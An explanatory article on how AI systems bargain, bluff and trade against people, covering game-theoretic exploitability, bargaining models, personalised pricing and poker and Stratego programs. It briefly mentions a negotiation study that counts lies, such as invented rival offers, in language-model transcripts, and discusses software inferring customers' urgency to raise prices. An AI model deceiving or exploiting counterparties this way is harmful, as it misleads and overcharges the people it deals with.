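# AI as a strategic opponent: how well AI systems bargain, bluff and trade against people, and the risk of exploitation

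## What strategic skill and exploitation mean

An AI system is a person's strategic opponent when their goals conflict and the best move for each depends on what the other does. This can happen in a hand of poker, online pricing, a share trade or the sale of a used car. People have always faced more skilled opponents, but the gap in skill may be wider when the opponent is software, and one program can deal with millions of people at once. How much people lose to such opponents, and when the loss amounts to a wrong, are questions for economists, computer scientists and lawyers.

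Much of the recent interest is in AI agents, which are systems that make offers, accept deals or trade without a person approving each step. Today they usually run on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal, and the party on the other side of the deal is the counterparty.

### Games, equilibrium and exploitability

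Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory. *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications* (Etessami, 2026) defines a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player will do in every situation that could arise. Players often move in turn, and they often know different things. A poker player cannot tell apart two situations that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards, so her strategy has to prescribe the same action in both.

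A situation is strategic when the other side is thinking too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who cross the second, and cobras kill 20% of those who cross the third. With nobody in pursuit, the traveller takes the safe bridge. But if an armed pursuer on the far bank can wait at any one bridge, the safe bridge is the obvious place to wait, so the bridge with falling rocks looks better. The pursuer may have thought of that as well, and the traveller may have anticipated this, and so on without end.

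Both sides should choose at random, with the right odds. If they care only about whether the fugitive survives, the fugitive should take the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%, while the pursuer should guard them 40%, 34% and 26% of the time. The fugitive then gets across alive in about 60% of cases. The fugitive uses the most dangerous bridge most often because the pursuer has the least reason to guard it. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own.

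The bridge game is also zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. So is rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to throw each shape a third of the time and the average result is zero. Suppose a player instead throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against the other player's actual strategy, is to throw paper every time. Paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses, compared with equilibrium play, to an opponent who plays the best response to it, so this player's exploitability is 0.25 points a round.

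A player who keeps to the even mix of rock, paper and scissors gains nothing on average from an opponent who favours rock. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents one learning method for games with and without hidden information, describes equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games as perfect defence, meaning that on average it does not lose to anyone. Equilibrium play can still profit when an opponent makes an outright mistake, such as folding an unbeatable hand at poker, but in rock-paper-scissors every throw does equally well against an even mix. To win more, a player has to leave the equilibrium. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) gives the example of an opponent who has thrown rock a thousand times in a row, against whom it seems sensible to throw paper more often.

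Exploiting a weak opponent can make a player exploitable too. A player who always throws paper has an exploitability of one point a round, since scissors always beats paper. Ganzfried and Sun point out that the opponent may have planned this, playing one way at first to profit from the response. This risk explains the interest in methods, described in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), that try to profit from weak play while still guaranteeing, on average, at least what equilibrium play would earn.

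Most commercial dealings are general-sum, meaning both sides can gain or both can lose. The textbook example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Etessami's version, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Perfect defence has no counterpart in general-sum games. As Ganzfried and Sun explain, these games can have many equilibria, and a player who follows one has no guaranteed result if the opponent follows a different one or none at all.

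### A used car in numbers

A party's walk-away value is what it gets if the negotiation fails. Negotiators call this a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". For example, a car seller with an $8,000 offer from a dealer will accept no less than that, and a buyer might pay up to $10,000 because above that price she would rather have a different car. Any price between the two limits leaves both sides better off than walking away. The surplus is their total gain from the deal compared with walking away, here $2,000.

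At a price of $9,500, the seller gains $1,500 and the buyer $500, so the seller's surplus share, the fraction of the surplus he receives, is 75%. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a large test of how well language models negotiate, calls this measure "pie share". The share depends heavily on walk-away values, which each side normally keeps to itself, so an onlooker who sees only the price cannot tell how evenly the surplus was split. If the dealer had offered $9,000, the surplus would have been $1,000 and the same price would have split it evenly.

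Haggling over the price is value claiming, because each extra $100 for the seller is $100 less for the buyer. Value creation makes the surplus larger. Suppose the seller also has a set of winter tyres that he could sell for $100 and that the buyer values at $500. Adding them to the deal raises the surplus from $2,000 to $2,400. At a new price of $9,700, the seller's gain rises from $1,500 to $1,600 and the buyer's from $500 to $800, although the seller's share drops from 75% to 67%. A skilled negotiator may therefore make more money while taking a smaller share, and a test that records only shares won't show that gain.

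Equilibrium does little to narrow down the price. If the buyer is convinced that the seller will never go below $9,500, her best response is to pay $9,500, and if the seller is convinced that the buyer will never go above $8,500, his best response is to accept $8,500. Both outcomes are equilibria, and much of the skill in bargaining is shaping what the other side believes. Better information also helps. The seller knows whether the gearbox is failing, and a buyer who offers $9,000 for any car of this model will hear mostly from owners whose cars are worth less. This is adverse selection, the loss a trader suffers because those willing to trade often know more than the trader does.

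### Two senses of "exploit"

In the technical sense, exploiting an opponent means profiting from their departure from equilibrium, as a player does by throwing paper against someone who plays rock too often, and it implies no blame. In the moral sense, which also underlies most legal complaints, it means taking unfair advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) illustrates the difference with a chess player, whom nobody condemns for exploiting a weak defence. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, however, treats exploiting a person as using her by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and argues that this is typically bad but not wrong by definition.

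Neither sense quite suits a study of AI bargaining. "Departure from equilibrium" is hard to define when a game has many equilibria, and using the moral sense means judging conduct before establishing the facts. *Strategic exploitation* here means gaining at another party's expense by using that party's errors, ignorance or weak position. Whether the gain is also wrongful is a separate question, as three versions of the car sale show.

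In one, the seller asks for $9,900, gives way slowly, answers questions about the car honestly, declines to say what he would accept, and settles at $9,500. He has used the buyer's ignorance of his limit, so this is mild strategic exploitation. It is hard to call it unfair, because the buyer also kept her limit to herself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a difference in information alone does not make a deal unfair, since universities charge for what their professors know.

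Now suppose the seller claims that another buyer has offered $9,400, when there is no such buyer. Nothing in game theory rules out bluffing. Ganzfried and Sun describe a tiny poker game in which one player, the bettor, holds a king or a jack with equal chance, and the other always holds a queen. With $2 already in the pot, the bettor stakes either $10 or $1, and the opponent calls or folds. The bettor's best strategy is to stake $10 on every king and on five out of six jacks, which earns 75 cents a hand on average. A bettor who never bluffs, and stakes $1 on every jack, reveals the card, and an opponent who has noticed can exploit this to win an average of 50 cents a hand.

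But poker players accept bluffing when they sit down, whereas a car buyer hasn't agreed to it. The encyclopedia treats deception as the clearest case of an unfair difference in information, and as characteristic of fraud. Everyone in a negotiation plausibly expects some vague bluffing, but it is much less plausible that they expect an invented rival. Zhu and colleagues draw a similar line when they count lies in transcripts. They count made-up facts used as leverage and false statements of one's own walk-away value as lies, but not "budget is tight".

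The last seller doesn't lie. He knows that the buyer's old car died this morning, that she starts a job forty miles away tomorrow and that she would pay $14,000, so he charges $13,000 for a car that sells elsewhere for about $9,500. She makes no mistake in accepting, because she has no other way to get to work, so this is not exploitation in the technical sense. Yet of these cases, this one troubles moral philosophers most. According to the encyclopedia, John Locke thought it unjust to charge the captain of a distressed ship 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100, but saw nothing wrong with selling corn at a high price in a town close to famine, where that was the market price for everyone.

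Surplus share doesn't reliably measure this kind of wrong. At a price of $13,000, a buyer whose limit is $14,000 keeps $1,000 of a $6,000 surplus, or 17%. An even more desperate buyer, who would pay $40,000, keeps $27,000 of $32,000, or 84%, so by this measure the needier buyer got the better deal. The encyclopedia makes the same objection with the example of a lost hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she takes 99.9% of the surplus, which would absurdly imply that she exploited the seller.

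Alan Wertheimer's alternative, which the encyclopedia also discusses, compares the price with what the goods would fetch in a competitive market free of undue pressure and unequal information. It gives the expected answer for the anchor, the water and the $13,000 car. It may also condemn too much, since someone who forgot her lunch is under pressure to buy a sandwich but has no grievance about the price. The amount and source of the pressure both seem to matter. The problem is pressing for AI because a firm whose software can infer from customers' messages how urgently they need something could routinely charge them more for it, as the seller does in Locke's anchor example.

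### Three kinds of AI opponent

Some programs compute a strategy for a single game, among them the poker programs that have beaten professionals. They are useful for research because researchers can measure their exploitability exactly when the game is small. *StratFormer* (2026), a study of how to adapt to weak opponents, ran a standard algorithm a million times through a test game with 936 distinguishable decision points, until the exploitability of the resulting strategy fell below one millionth. In large games nobody can calculate the best response exactly. Researchers can instead train a second program to hunt for weaknesses, as in *Approximate exploitability* (2020), but its winnings are only a minimum estimate of exploitability, since a better attacker might win more. Matches against human experts show who plays better under fixed rules with known payoffs, but they are weak evidence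 of skill in a car sale, where the parties can create value or walk away.

A shop or trading firm that uses a learning algorithm to set prices or trade gives it a target, usually profit, and lets it adjust prices or orders based on the results. The algorithm may end up charging more to people who do not shop around, even if it does not model customers as opponents. Records of these systems in use cover real customers spending their own money, which no laboratory can offer. But the records usually lack the walk-away values needed to calculate a surplus share. When prices rise after a firm installs new software, it is also hard to tell whether the software, costs or demand caused the increase.

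General language model agents can bargain in ordinary language about almost anything. If experimenters give each side its walk-away value in advance, they can calculate exactly how much of the surplus each side wins. Zhu and colleagues did this with business students at one American university, who exchanged messages with OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, for up to six rounds. The students had taken a full course in negotiation, so they were a demanding but unrepresentative comparison. They played for course credit and a $200 lottery rather than their own money. In the price-only exercise, the student always sold and the AI always bought, so any advantage for the AI could partly come from the buyer's role. Narrower laboratory tasks built around one predictable human error can isolate how a program exploits it, but they resemble real purchases even less.

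Bargaining between two AI agents is far cheaper to study than bargaining with people. The same team collected more than 25,000 transcripts of it, compared with 167 sessions with people, and had every pair of models swap roles so that neither was always the buyer. A sample this large ranks the models reliably against one another. It cannot show how much a person would have lost in the weaker model's place, because people make different mistakes.

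## What theory predicts when one side reasons better

### The guaranteed minimum in zero-sum games

In some games, a person can protect herself completely against a better strategist. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, published in 1928, applies when two players have exactly opposed interests and a finite number of strategies, and can choose among them at random. Every such game has a value, which is the average result that the first player can guarantee whatever the second does, and that the second can prevent the first from exceeding. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, and a player can guarantee it against any opponent by choosing each throw at random with equal probability.

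In harder games, the theorem still guarantees that a safe strategy exists, but it gives a person no practical way to find or play it. Even computers can only approximate such a strategy in a game as large as no-limit Texas hold'em. For such games, Jeary and Turrini judge safety against the worst result that a program's own approximate strategy could suffer, instead of the true value of the game.

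Playing safe also gives up the chance to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Always throwing paper against the player who throws rock half the time earns 0.25 points a round, but loses a point a round if he switches to scissors. A compromise is to throw paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, which earns about 0.17 points a round and risks an average loss of at most 0.33. McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call such a strategy ε-safe, where ε is the most the player can lose compared with playing safe, here a third of a point a round.

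Whether to always throw paper depends on how likely a trap is. If there is a one-in-five chance that the opponent will answer with scissors, the expected loss cancels the expected gain. If the chance is smaller, paper is worth throwing. Programs that estimate an opponent's habits have to make the same judgement. According to *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, existing methods are often vulnerable to errors in the estimate and to deceptive opponents.

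Most designers of superhuman game programs have chosen safety. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces could move to. In one position, a gamble wins immediately at least half the time against any opponent, but leaves the player three points of material down if it fails. The gamble is probably the best move against a perfect player, but a slower endgame would probably win more often against a much weaker one. Obscuro cannot take that weakness into account because it does not model its opponents. A beginner may therefore do better against an equilibrium program than against one built to exploit beginners.

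Over many rounds, a program can get most of the profit from exploiting an opponent and most of the safety of equilibrium play. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) compares a standard learning algorithm with a more cautious one. The standard algorithm immediately took almost as much as possible from a predictable opponent that equilibrium play did not exploit at all, but it lost money to an opponent that strayed from equilibrium in only about 5% of rounds. The cautious algorithm beat both opponents while risking almost nothing. It began exploiting the predictable one later, then won at a similar rate. That delay was its main disadvantage, and it matters little to a program that plays the same person thousands of times.

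This protection does not carry over to bargaining. In a zero-sum game, an opponent gains whatever the player loses, so he helps himself most by hurting the player most. In a negotiation, the worst he can do is refuse every deal, which hurts him as well. A car buyer can therefore guarantee herself only what she would get by walking away, and how much more she gets depends on the seller.

### Patience

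Standard bargaining theory leaves out differences in skill. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) follows the mathematician John Nash in assuming that the two sides are highly rational and "equal in bargaining skill", and leaves the question of how to bargain better to psychology. The theory therefore shows how much a side gains from a strong position when both sides play perfectly. A side is in a stronger position, for example, if delay hurts it less than it hurts the other side.

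In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. In the best-known version, there is no limit on the number of rounds, each player knows how much the other loses by waiting, and neither believes a threat that the other would not want to carry out. A player's patience, δ, is the value today of $1 received one round later, so at a δ of 0.9 that dollar is worth 90 cents now.

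Let *x* be the share that the first player keeps when she proposes, and *y* the share that the second player keeps when he proposes. If he refuses her offer, he can get *y* one round later, which is worth δ₂*y* to him now. She offers him exactly that and keeps *x* = 1 − δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − δ₁*x*. Combining the two equations gives

*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both players have a δ of 0.9, the first gets 0.1/0.19, or 0.526 of the surplus. If the first player's δ rises to 0.99 and the second's stays at 0.9, the first gets 0.1/0.109, or 0.917. In the used-car sale, where the seller would accept $8,000 and the buyer would pay $10,000, this raises the price from about $9,053 to $9,835 if the seller makes the first offer. Moving first has little effect on this result, since the impatient buyer would get only 9% of the surplus even if she made the first offer.

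Faster bargaining doesn't help the less patient side either. As the time between offers shrinks, the split comes to depend only on how fast each side loses value from delay relative to the other, and a side that loses value a tenth as fast gets ten elevenths of the surplus. In a harsher version of the model, each side bears a fixed cost per round instead of discounting. The side with the lower cost, even if it is lower by only a cent, then takes the whole surplus if it makes the first offer, and all but its own cost of one round if the other side does. Sending one more message costs a software agent far less than it costs a busy person, so this version predicts that the person gets almost nothing. That prediction is too extreme to take literally, but it shows how much the cost of haggling can affect the split.

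When a program bargains on someone's behalf, the δ that matters belongs to whoever receives the money. A car dealer who pays interest on unsold cars is impatient, and so is a hotel owner with a room empty tonight, however long their chatbots can keep talking. Software does reduce the cost of haggling, because the firm no longer pays a salesman by the hour and the program can serve other customers at the same time. Whether AI agents bargain as patiently as they are instructed to has to be tested by experiment.

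A buyer who might give up at any moment also weakens the machine's advantage. Binmore and colleagues describe a version in which neither side minds waiting, but each refusal risks ending the talks for good. If that risk is 10% and both sides get nothing when talks end this way, they bargain as if their δ were 0.9, and the first mover again gets a share of 0.526. The machine gains nothing from its patience in this version because both sides face the same risk.

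Skill can matter when bargainers lack full knowledge. If a seller does not know how urgently a buyer needs a car, a buyer in a hurry may gain by acting as if she could wait all month, and the seller gains by detecting the bluff. A buyer who writes that she needs the car by Monday has told the seller she is in a hurry.

The exact formula also requires a finely divisible sum. If two players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and share a δ above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues thought this case unusual. It may be less unusual for software that can make an offer every second, since a second's delay in a car sale costs neither side as much as a cent, and in that case theory again does not determine the price.

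### Commitment

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that intelligence and skill in debate can be handicaps in a negotiation. When many prices would suit both sides better than no deal, the side that visibly cannot give way often wins.

In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. This works if the buyer cannot undo the bet, the seller knows about it and has not already made a similar commitment, and the seller would rather have $16,000 than keep the house.

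Schelling pointed out that an agent with instructions it cannot change has the same advantage. If a firm gives its sales software a minimum price and no authority to go below it, a customer cannot get a lower price by arguing. Price tags in shops have long had the same effect. But the firm can always change the minimum, much as Schelling's seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. The commitment is not real if the customer can reach a manager, wait a week for a new price, or talk the agent below its minimum.

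Large firms have a further advantage over a customer buying one car, because they have many other negotiations under way and can say that a concession to one customer would mean a concession to all. Quoting each customer a different, private price weakens this argument, because a concession that nobody else hears about sets no precedent. In repeated games, a player can commit to a whole pattern of responses. "Extortion" strategies use this kind of commitment to reward the other side for cooperating while keeping most of the gain.

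Committing to a demand fails when the other side has also committed to one. Suppose that two flexible bargainers split a $2,000 surplus evenly, that a firm bargainer demands $1,500 and gets it from a flexible one, and that two firm bargainers make no deal. Being firm earns more than being flexible as long as fewer than half of the other bargainers are firm. If people choose whichever approach earns more, about half end up firm. A quarter of meetings then end without a deal, and the average gain per person is $750, compared with $1,000 if nobody could commit.

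Binmore and colleagues describe a 1982 model by the economist Vincent Crawford in which bargainers can back down from their demands but face an uncertain penalty for doing so. They report that raising the penalty does not necessarily make deadlock less likely. The economist Rasmusen points out that whoever has the larger share loses more if the talks collapse, and so has less reason to be tough.

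Refusal works best early, before the other side has committed to a threat or a price. Schelling observed that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he cannot find at home, but that the customer gains nothing by being out of town once the threat is irrevocable. A shopper who sets a strict budget before she contacts the seller, and makes sure he knows it, may stop him from committing to a higher price. If she announces the budget after he has committed, they will probably not make a deal.

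### Knowing what the buyer would pay

A seller who knows the most a buyer will pay has less need for patience or commitment. Suppose buyers value a product at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one seller can supply it at no cost. Each buyer wants one unit, cannot resell it, and accepts any price up to her value.

If the seller posts a single price *p*, the share of people who buy is (100 − *p*)/100, so the seller earns *p*(100 − *p*)/100 per potential customer. This is highest at a price of 50, where half of them buy and the seller earns 25 per potential customer. Buyers gain 25 each on average, or 12.5 per potential customer. Supplying the other half would cost nothing, so leaving them out wastes another 12.5 per potential customer.

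A seller who knows each buyer's exact value charges each buyer that amount. Everyone buys, the seller earns 50 on average and buyers gain nothing. Total surplus rises from 37.5 to 50, which is an improvement if only the total counts. A buyer who values the product at 80 sees her gain fall from 30 to zero. A buyer who values it at 30 now gets the product, but at a price that leaves her no better off.

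A seller's partial knowledge about buyers can help or hurt them. If the seller can tell only which half of the range a buyer is in, the best prices are 25 for the lower half and 50 for the upper half. The upper half pay the same as before, and some of the lower half now buy. If the seller can tell which quarter a buyer is in, the best prices are 12.5, 25, 50 and 75, so the top quarter pay 75 instead of 50.

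| What the seller knows about each buyer | Seller earns | Buyers gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one price for all) | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Which half of the range | 31.25 | 15.63 | 46.88 |
| Which quarter of the range | 39.06 | 10.16 | 49.22 |
| Exact value | 50 | 0 | 50 |

*Averages per potential customer, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100 and no costs.*

In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) proved that the outcome for seller and buyers depends on how the seller's information sorts buyers into groups. Different sortings can produce any outcome in which the seller earns at least as much as it would by charging everyone the best single price, buyers do not lose, and the total gains do not exceed the maximum. In the example above, buyers could get anything from 0 to 25 while the seller still earns only 25.

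In the paper's example, five values from 1 to 5 are equally common among customers. The best single price is 3, which earns the seller 1.8 per potential customer and leaves buyers a gain of 0.6. The paper then sorts customers into groups in which several prices earn the seller the same profit. In the largest group, with two fifths of all customers, half value the product at 1 and the rest have higher values, in proportions that make every price from 1 to 5 equally profitable. Buyers gain 1.2, twice as much as before, if the seller charges the lowest of the equally profitable prices in each group, and nothing if the seller charges the highest. The seller's profit is 1.8 in both cases.

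The outcome for buyers therefore depends heavily on who controls the information. Bergemann and colleagues note that an internet company selling customer data to sellers has an incentive to sell as much as possible, but a company that wanted to help consumers, perhaps under pressure from regulators, could release data that leads to low prices. A seller whose own software can work out what customers would pay has no reason to stop at the second row of the table, where buyers do best, because each further row brings more profit.

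### What limits the loss

The results for patience and pricing assume that the buyer has no better alternative. In the model of Binmore and colleagues, an outside option affects the price only if the party would really take it, in which case it sets the price. If the impatient car buyer, who was going to pay $9,835, finds the same car elsewhere for $9,900, theory predicts no change, because she already expects a better deal. If the other price is $9,400, the seller has to match it.

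They warn that small changes in procedure can alter this result. In the basic model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side gets a last chance to save the deal. If a party can instead leave as soon as its own offer is refused, as in fast trading by telephone, "this is my final offer" may become a believable threat, and several outcomes are possible. AI agents that close deals in seconds may be closer to the telephone case.

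The effect of competition also depends on how the bargaining is organised. Binmore and colleagues consider a seller with one item, which he can give up at no cost, and two buyers. Suppose one would pay up to 150 and the other up to 100. If the seller bargains by telephone with one buyer at a time, and can switch only when it is his turn to make an offer, the price is about 75, as if the second buyer did not exist. If both buyers hear his offers and bid against each other, the price is about 100. By the same logic, a shopper who talks to one sales agent after another may gain less than one who makes the agents bid against each other. Strong competition can also reverse the result for personalised pricing. If two sellers with no costs both know what every buyer would pay, and keep undercutting each other, the price falls to zero and buyers keep the entire 50.

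A seller who wants customers to come back will exploit them less to protect its reputation, but only if they find out how they were treated. A customer who sees only her own price cannot tell if her neighbour paid half as much.

A buyer's last protection is refusing to deal. If she knows what a car is worth to her, she can always turn it down, so she cannot end up worse off than if she had never met the seller. Refusing protects her less against adverse selection. The bargaining and pricing models above leave out adverse selection by assuming that each side knows what the deal is worth to it.

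Buyers can also protect themselves by keeping private the most they would pay, though this makes some mutually beneficial deals fail. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered one seller and one buyer of an object, each of whom knows only their own valuation and can refuse to trade. If it is uncertain which of them values the object more, no bargaining procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values it more, unless an outsider subsidises them.

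Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Trading whenever the buyer's value is higher would produce an average gain of 16.7 per meeting. If the seller names a take-it-or-leave-it price, her best choice is halfway between her cost and 100. A seller with a cost of 40 asks for 70 and loses every buyer whose value is between 40 and 70. Such lost sales reduce the average gain to 12.5. Even the best possible procedure reaches only about 14.1, because it produces no trade when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by less than 25.

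Some worthwhile deals fail because both sides have a reason to misstate their limits. To remove that reason and still complete every worthwhile deal, a procedure would have to charge the buyer only the seller's cost and pay the seller the buyer's full value. Somebody else would have to cover the difference, which equals the whole gain from the trade. Giving both sides better software would not solve this, since Myerson and Satterthwaite already assume that both reason perfectly. A seller who knew the buyer's limit would complete every worthwhile deal, but would keep all the gains.

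Real traders don't reason perfectly. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies traders who think only a limited number of steps ahead about each other. It finds that the best trading rules for them have a new feature, "tacit exploitation of predictably incorrect beliefs". A marketplace designer can therefore also use people's mistakes, in this case to get more deals done.

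The impossibility result has exceptions. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have. They show that fully efficient trade is then possible if private information does not affect preferences too strongly. They also list earlier results showing that the waste disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so having more traders reduces missed deals as well as any one seller's power.

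## AI against experts in poker, Diplomacy and Stratego

A safe strategy exists for every two-player zero-sum game, but until 2015 nobody had come close to computing one for a game with hidden information that people play competitively. Chess programs look several moves ahead and estimate how good each resulting position is, a method that does not work for these games. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. If a program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will play the equilibrium strategy, choosing each throw a third of the time, then every throw scores zero on average. The program may as well throw rock every time, and an opponent who notices can win by throwing paper.

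Poker has the same difficulty on a larger scale. A player who never bluffs reveals the strength of her hand when she bets, so a program has to work out what it would do with every hand it might hold.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Brown and Sandholm report that every competitive Texas hold'em program of the preceding six years computed its strategy with some form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which builds on a simple rule called regret matching.

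Suppose a player throws rock and loses to paper. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Paper would have tied, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better. These differences are the player's regrets: 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round she chooses each throw with probability proportional to its regret, so she throws rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

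*Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) continues the example for two more rounds. The player throws scissors and loses to rock, which adds 1 to the total for rock and 2 to the total for paper. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 1, 3 and 2, so she plays them with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Then she throws rock and beats scissors. Paper would have scored 2 less and scissors 1 less, so all three totals become 1 and she will play each move with equal probability in the next round, which will change the totals again. When both players use the rule, their average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium, even though the strategy in any one round may be far from it.

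Regret matching needs a running total for every strategy, or complete plan of play, and poker has too many. A player with 100 decision points and two choices at each has more than 10<sup>30</sup> plans. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) explains that CFR needs a total only for each action at each decision point. In this example, that is 200 totals. A decision point here is an "information set", a group of situations that look the same to the player.

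To compare actions at an information set *I*, CFR calculates what reaching it is worth to player *i*. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) writes this counterfactual value as

*v*ᵢ(*I*) = Σ<sub>h</sub> Σ<sub>z</sub> π₋ᵢ(*h*) π(*h*, *z*) *u*ᵢ(*z*).

Here *h* runs over the situations in the group and *z* over the possible endings, *u*ᵢ(*z*) is the player's payoff at *z*, and π(*h*, *z*) is the probability of reaching *z* from *h*. The term π₋ᵢ(*h*) is the probability that chance and the other players make the moves that lead to *h*. It leaves out the player's own earlier choices, so CFR can still evaluate an action in a situation that the player currently avoids. The regret for an action is its counterfactual value minus that of the player's current mix of actions.

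The small poker game described earlier, in which a bettor holds a king or a jack against a queen, shows how this arithmetic produces bluffing. Each player has put $1 in the pot, and at first both choose at random. With a jack, betting $10 wins $1 if the opponent folds and loses $11 if she calls, an average loss of $5. Betting $1 loses 50 cents on average, and choosing at random between the two bets loses $2.75, so the small bet is $2.25 better than the random choice. CFR multiplies this difference by one half, the chance of holding a jack, and records a regret of 1.125 for the small bet and −1.125 for the large one. The same calculation favours the large bet with a king, and it favours calling for the opponent.

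So in the second round the bettor stakes $10 only on kings, and the opponent calls and loses $11 every time. Her regret for not folding rises sharply, so in the third round she folds to a $10 stake 95% of the time. Bluffing with a jack would now make money. The total for that bluff rises each round and turns positive after the sixth. In the seventh, the bettor stakes $10 on about 6% of jacks, although the program has no instruction to bluff. Over many more rounds, the program's average strategy approaches the equilibrium, in which the bettor bluffs with five jacks out of six.

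*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) summarises the proof that regret matching at each information set works for a whole game. A player's total regret cannot exceed the sum of her regrets at all information sets, and regret matching ensures that each of these grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds therefore cuts the bound on average regret to a tenth, and in practice the average falls much faster. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have almost no average regret, their average strategies are almost an equilibrium. No such guarantee exists for games with more than two players or games where players share an interest.

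A program that learns this way plays both sides itself, which researchers call self-play, and needs no records of human games.

### Poker, from two players to six

The first result came from calculation, not a match. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) reported that they had "essentially weakly solved" two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Their program, Cepheus, plays so close to equilibrium that a lifetime of play would be too short to show a reliable profit against it. It used CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization that resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action that once did badly can return as soon as it starts to do well. In the king-and-jack game, this change alone would bring the bluff back in the fourth round.

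Limit hold'em has about 10<sup>13</sup> decision points. No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have, has about 10<sup>161</sup>, too many for any computer to go through even once. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how the program Libratus dealt with this. Libratus first solved a simplified game in which similar bets and similar hands counted as identical, and used the solution as a "blueprint". In the later betting rounds, it worked out a finer strategy for the rest of the hand, under the constraint that the opponent should do about as badly as under the blueprint, whatever cards she held. Without this constraint, an opponent could profit by playing differently from what the program assumed.

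In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in two-player poker. It beat each of them individually and won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands overall (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes). Strong professionals win about 5 per 100 against their usual opponents. Libratus's opponents searched for bet sizes that it handled poorly, and each night it computed better responses to the sizes they had used most. Libratus made almost no attempt to exploit their mistakes. A rival program, DeepStack, had also beaten professionals, though not specialists in the two-player game.

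Pluribus (2019) played poker in its usual six-player form, where equilibrium play, as in general-sum games, doesn't guarantee that a player will avoid losing on average. Brown and Sandholm therefore dropped equilibrium as the goal and tried to beat people instead. Pluribus searches only part of the way through a hand, then assumes that each player can finish it in one of four ways: following the blueprint strategy, or folding, calling or raising more often than the blueprint would. An unbalanced strategy does badly against at least one of these, so the search avoids it.

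Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of thirteen who had each won more than $1 million. Two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it and lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands. Even after a correction for luck, both margins are only about twice their standard errors, so Pluribus was probably the better player, but by an uncertain amount. Computing its blueprint, the strategy it prepared before play, would have cost about $144 on rented machines.

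### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 starting hands in hold'em, so a program cannot consider everything its opponent might have. DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, learned by playing against itself and did not use search during games. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on an online Stratego site, but the best human players remained ahead, according to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*.

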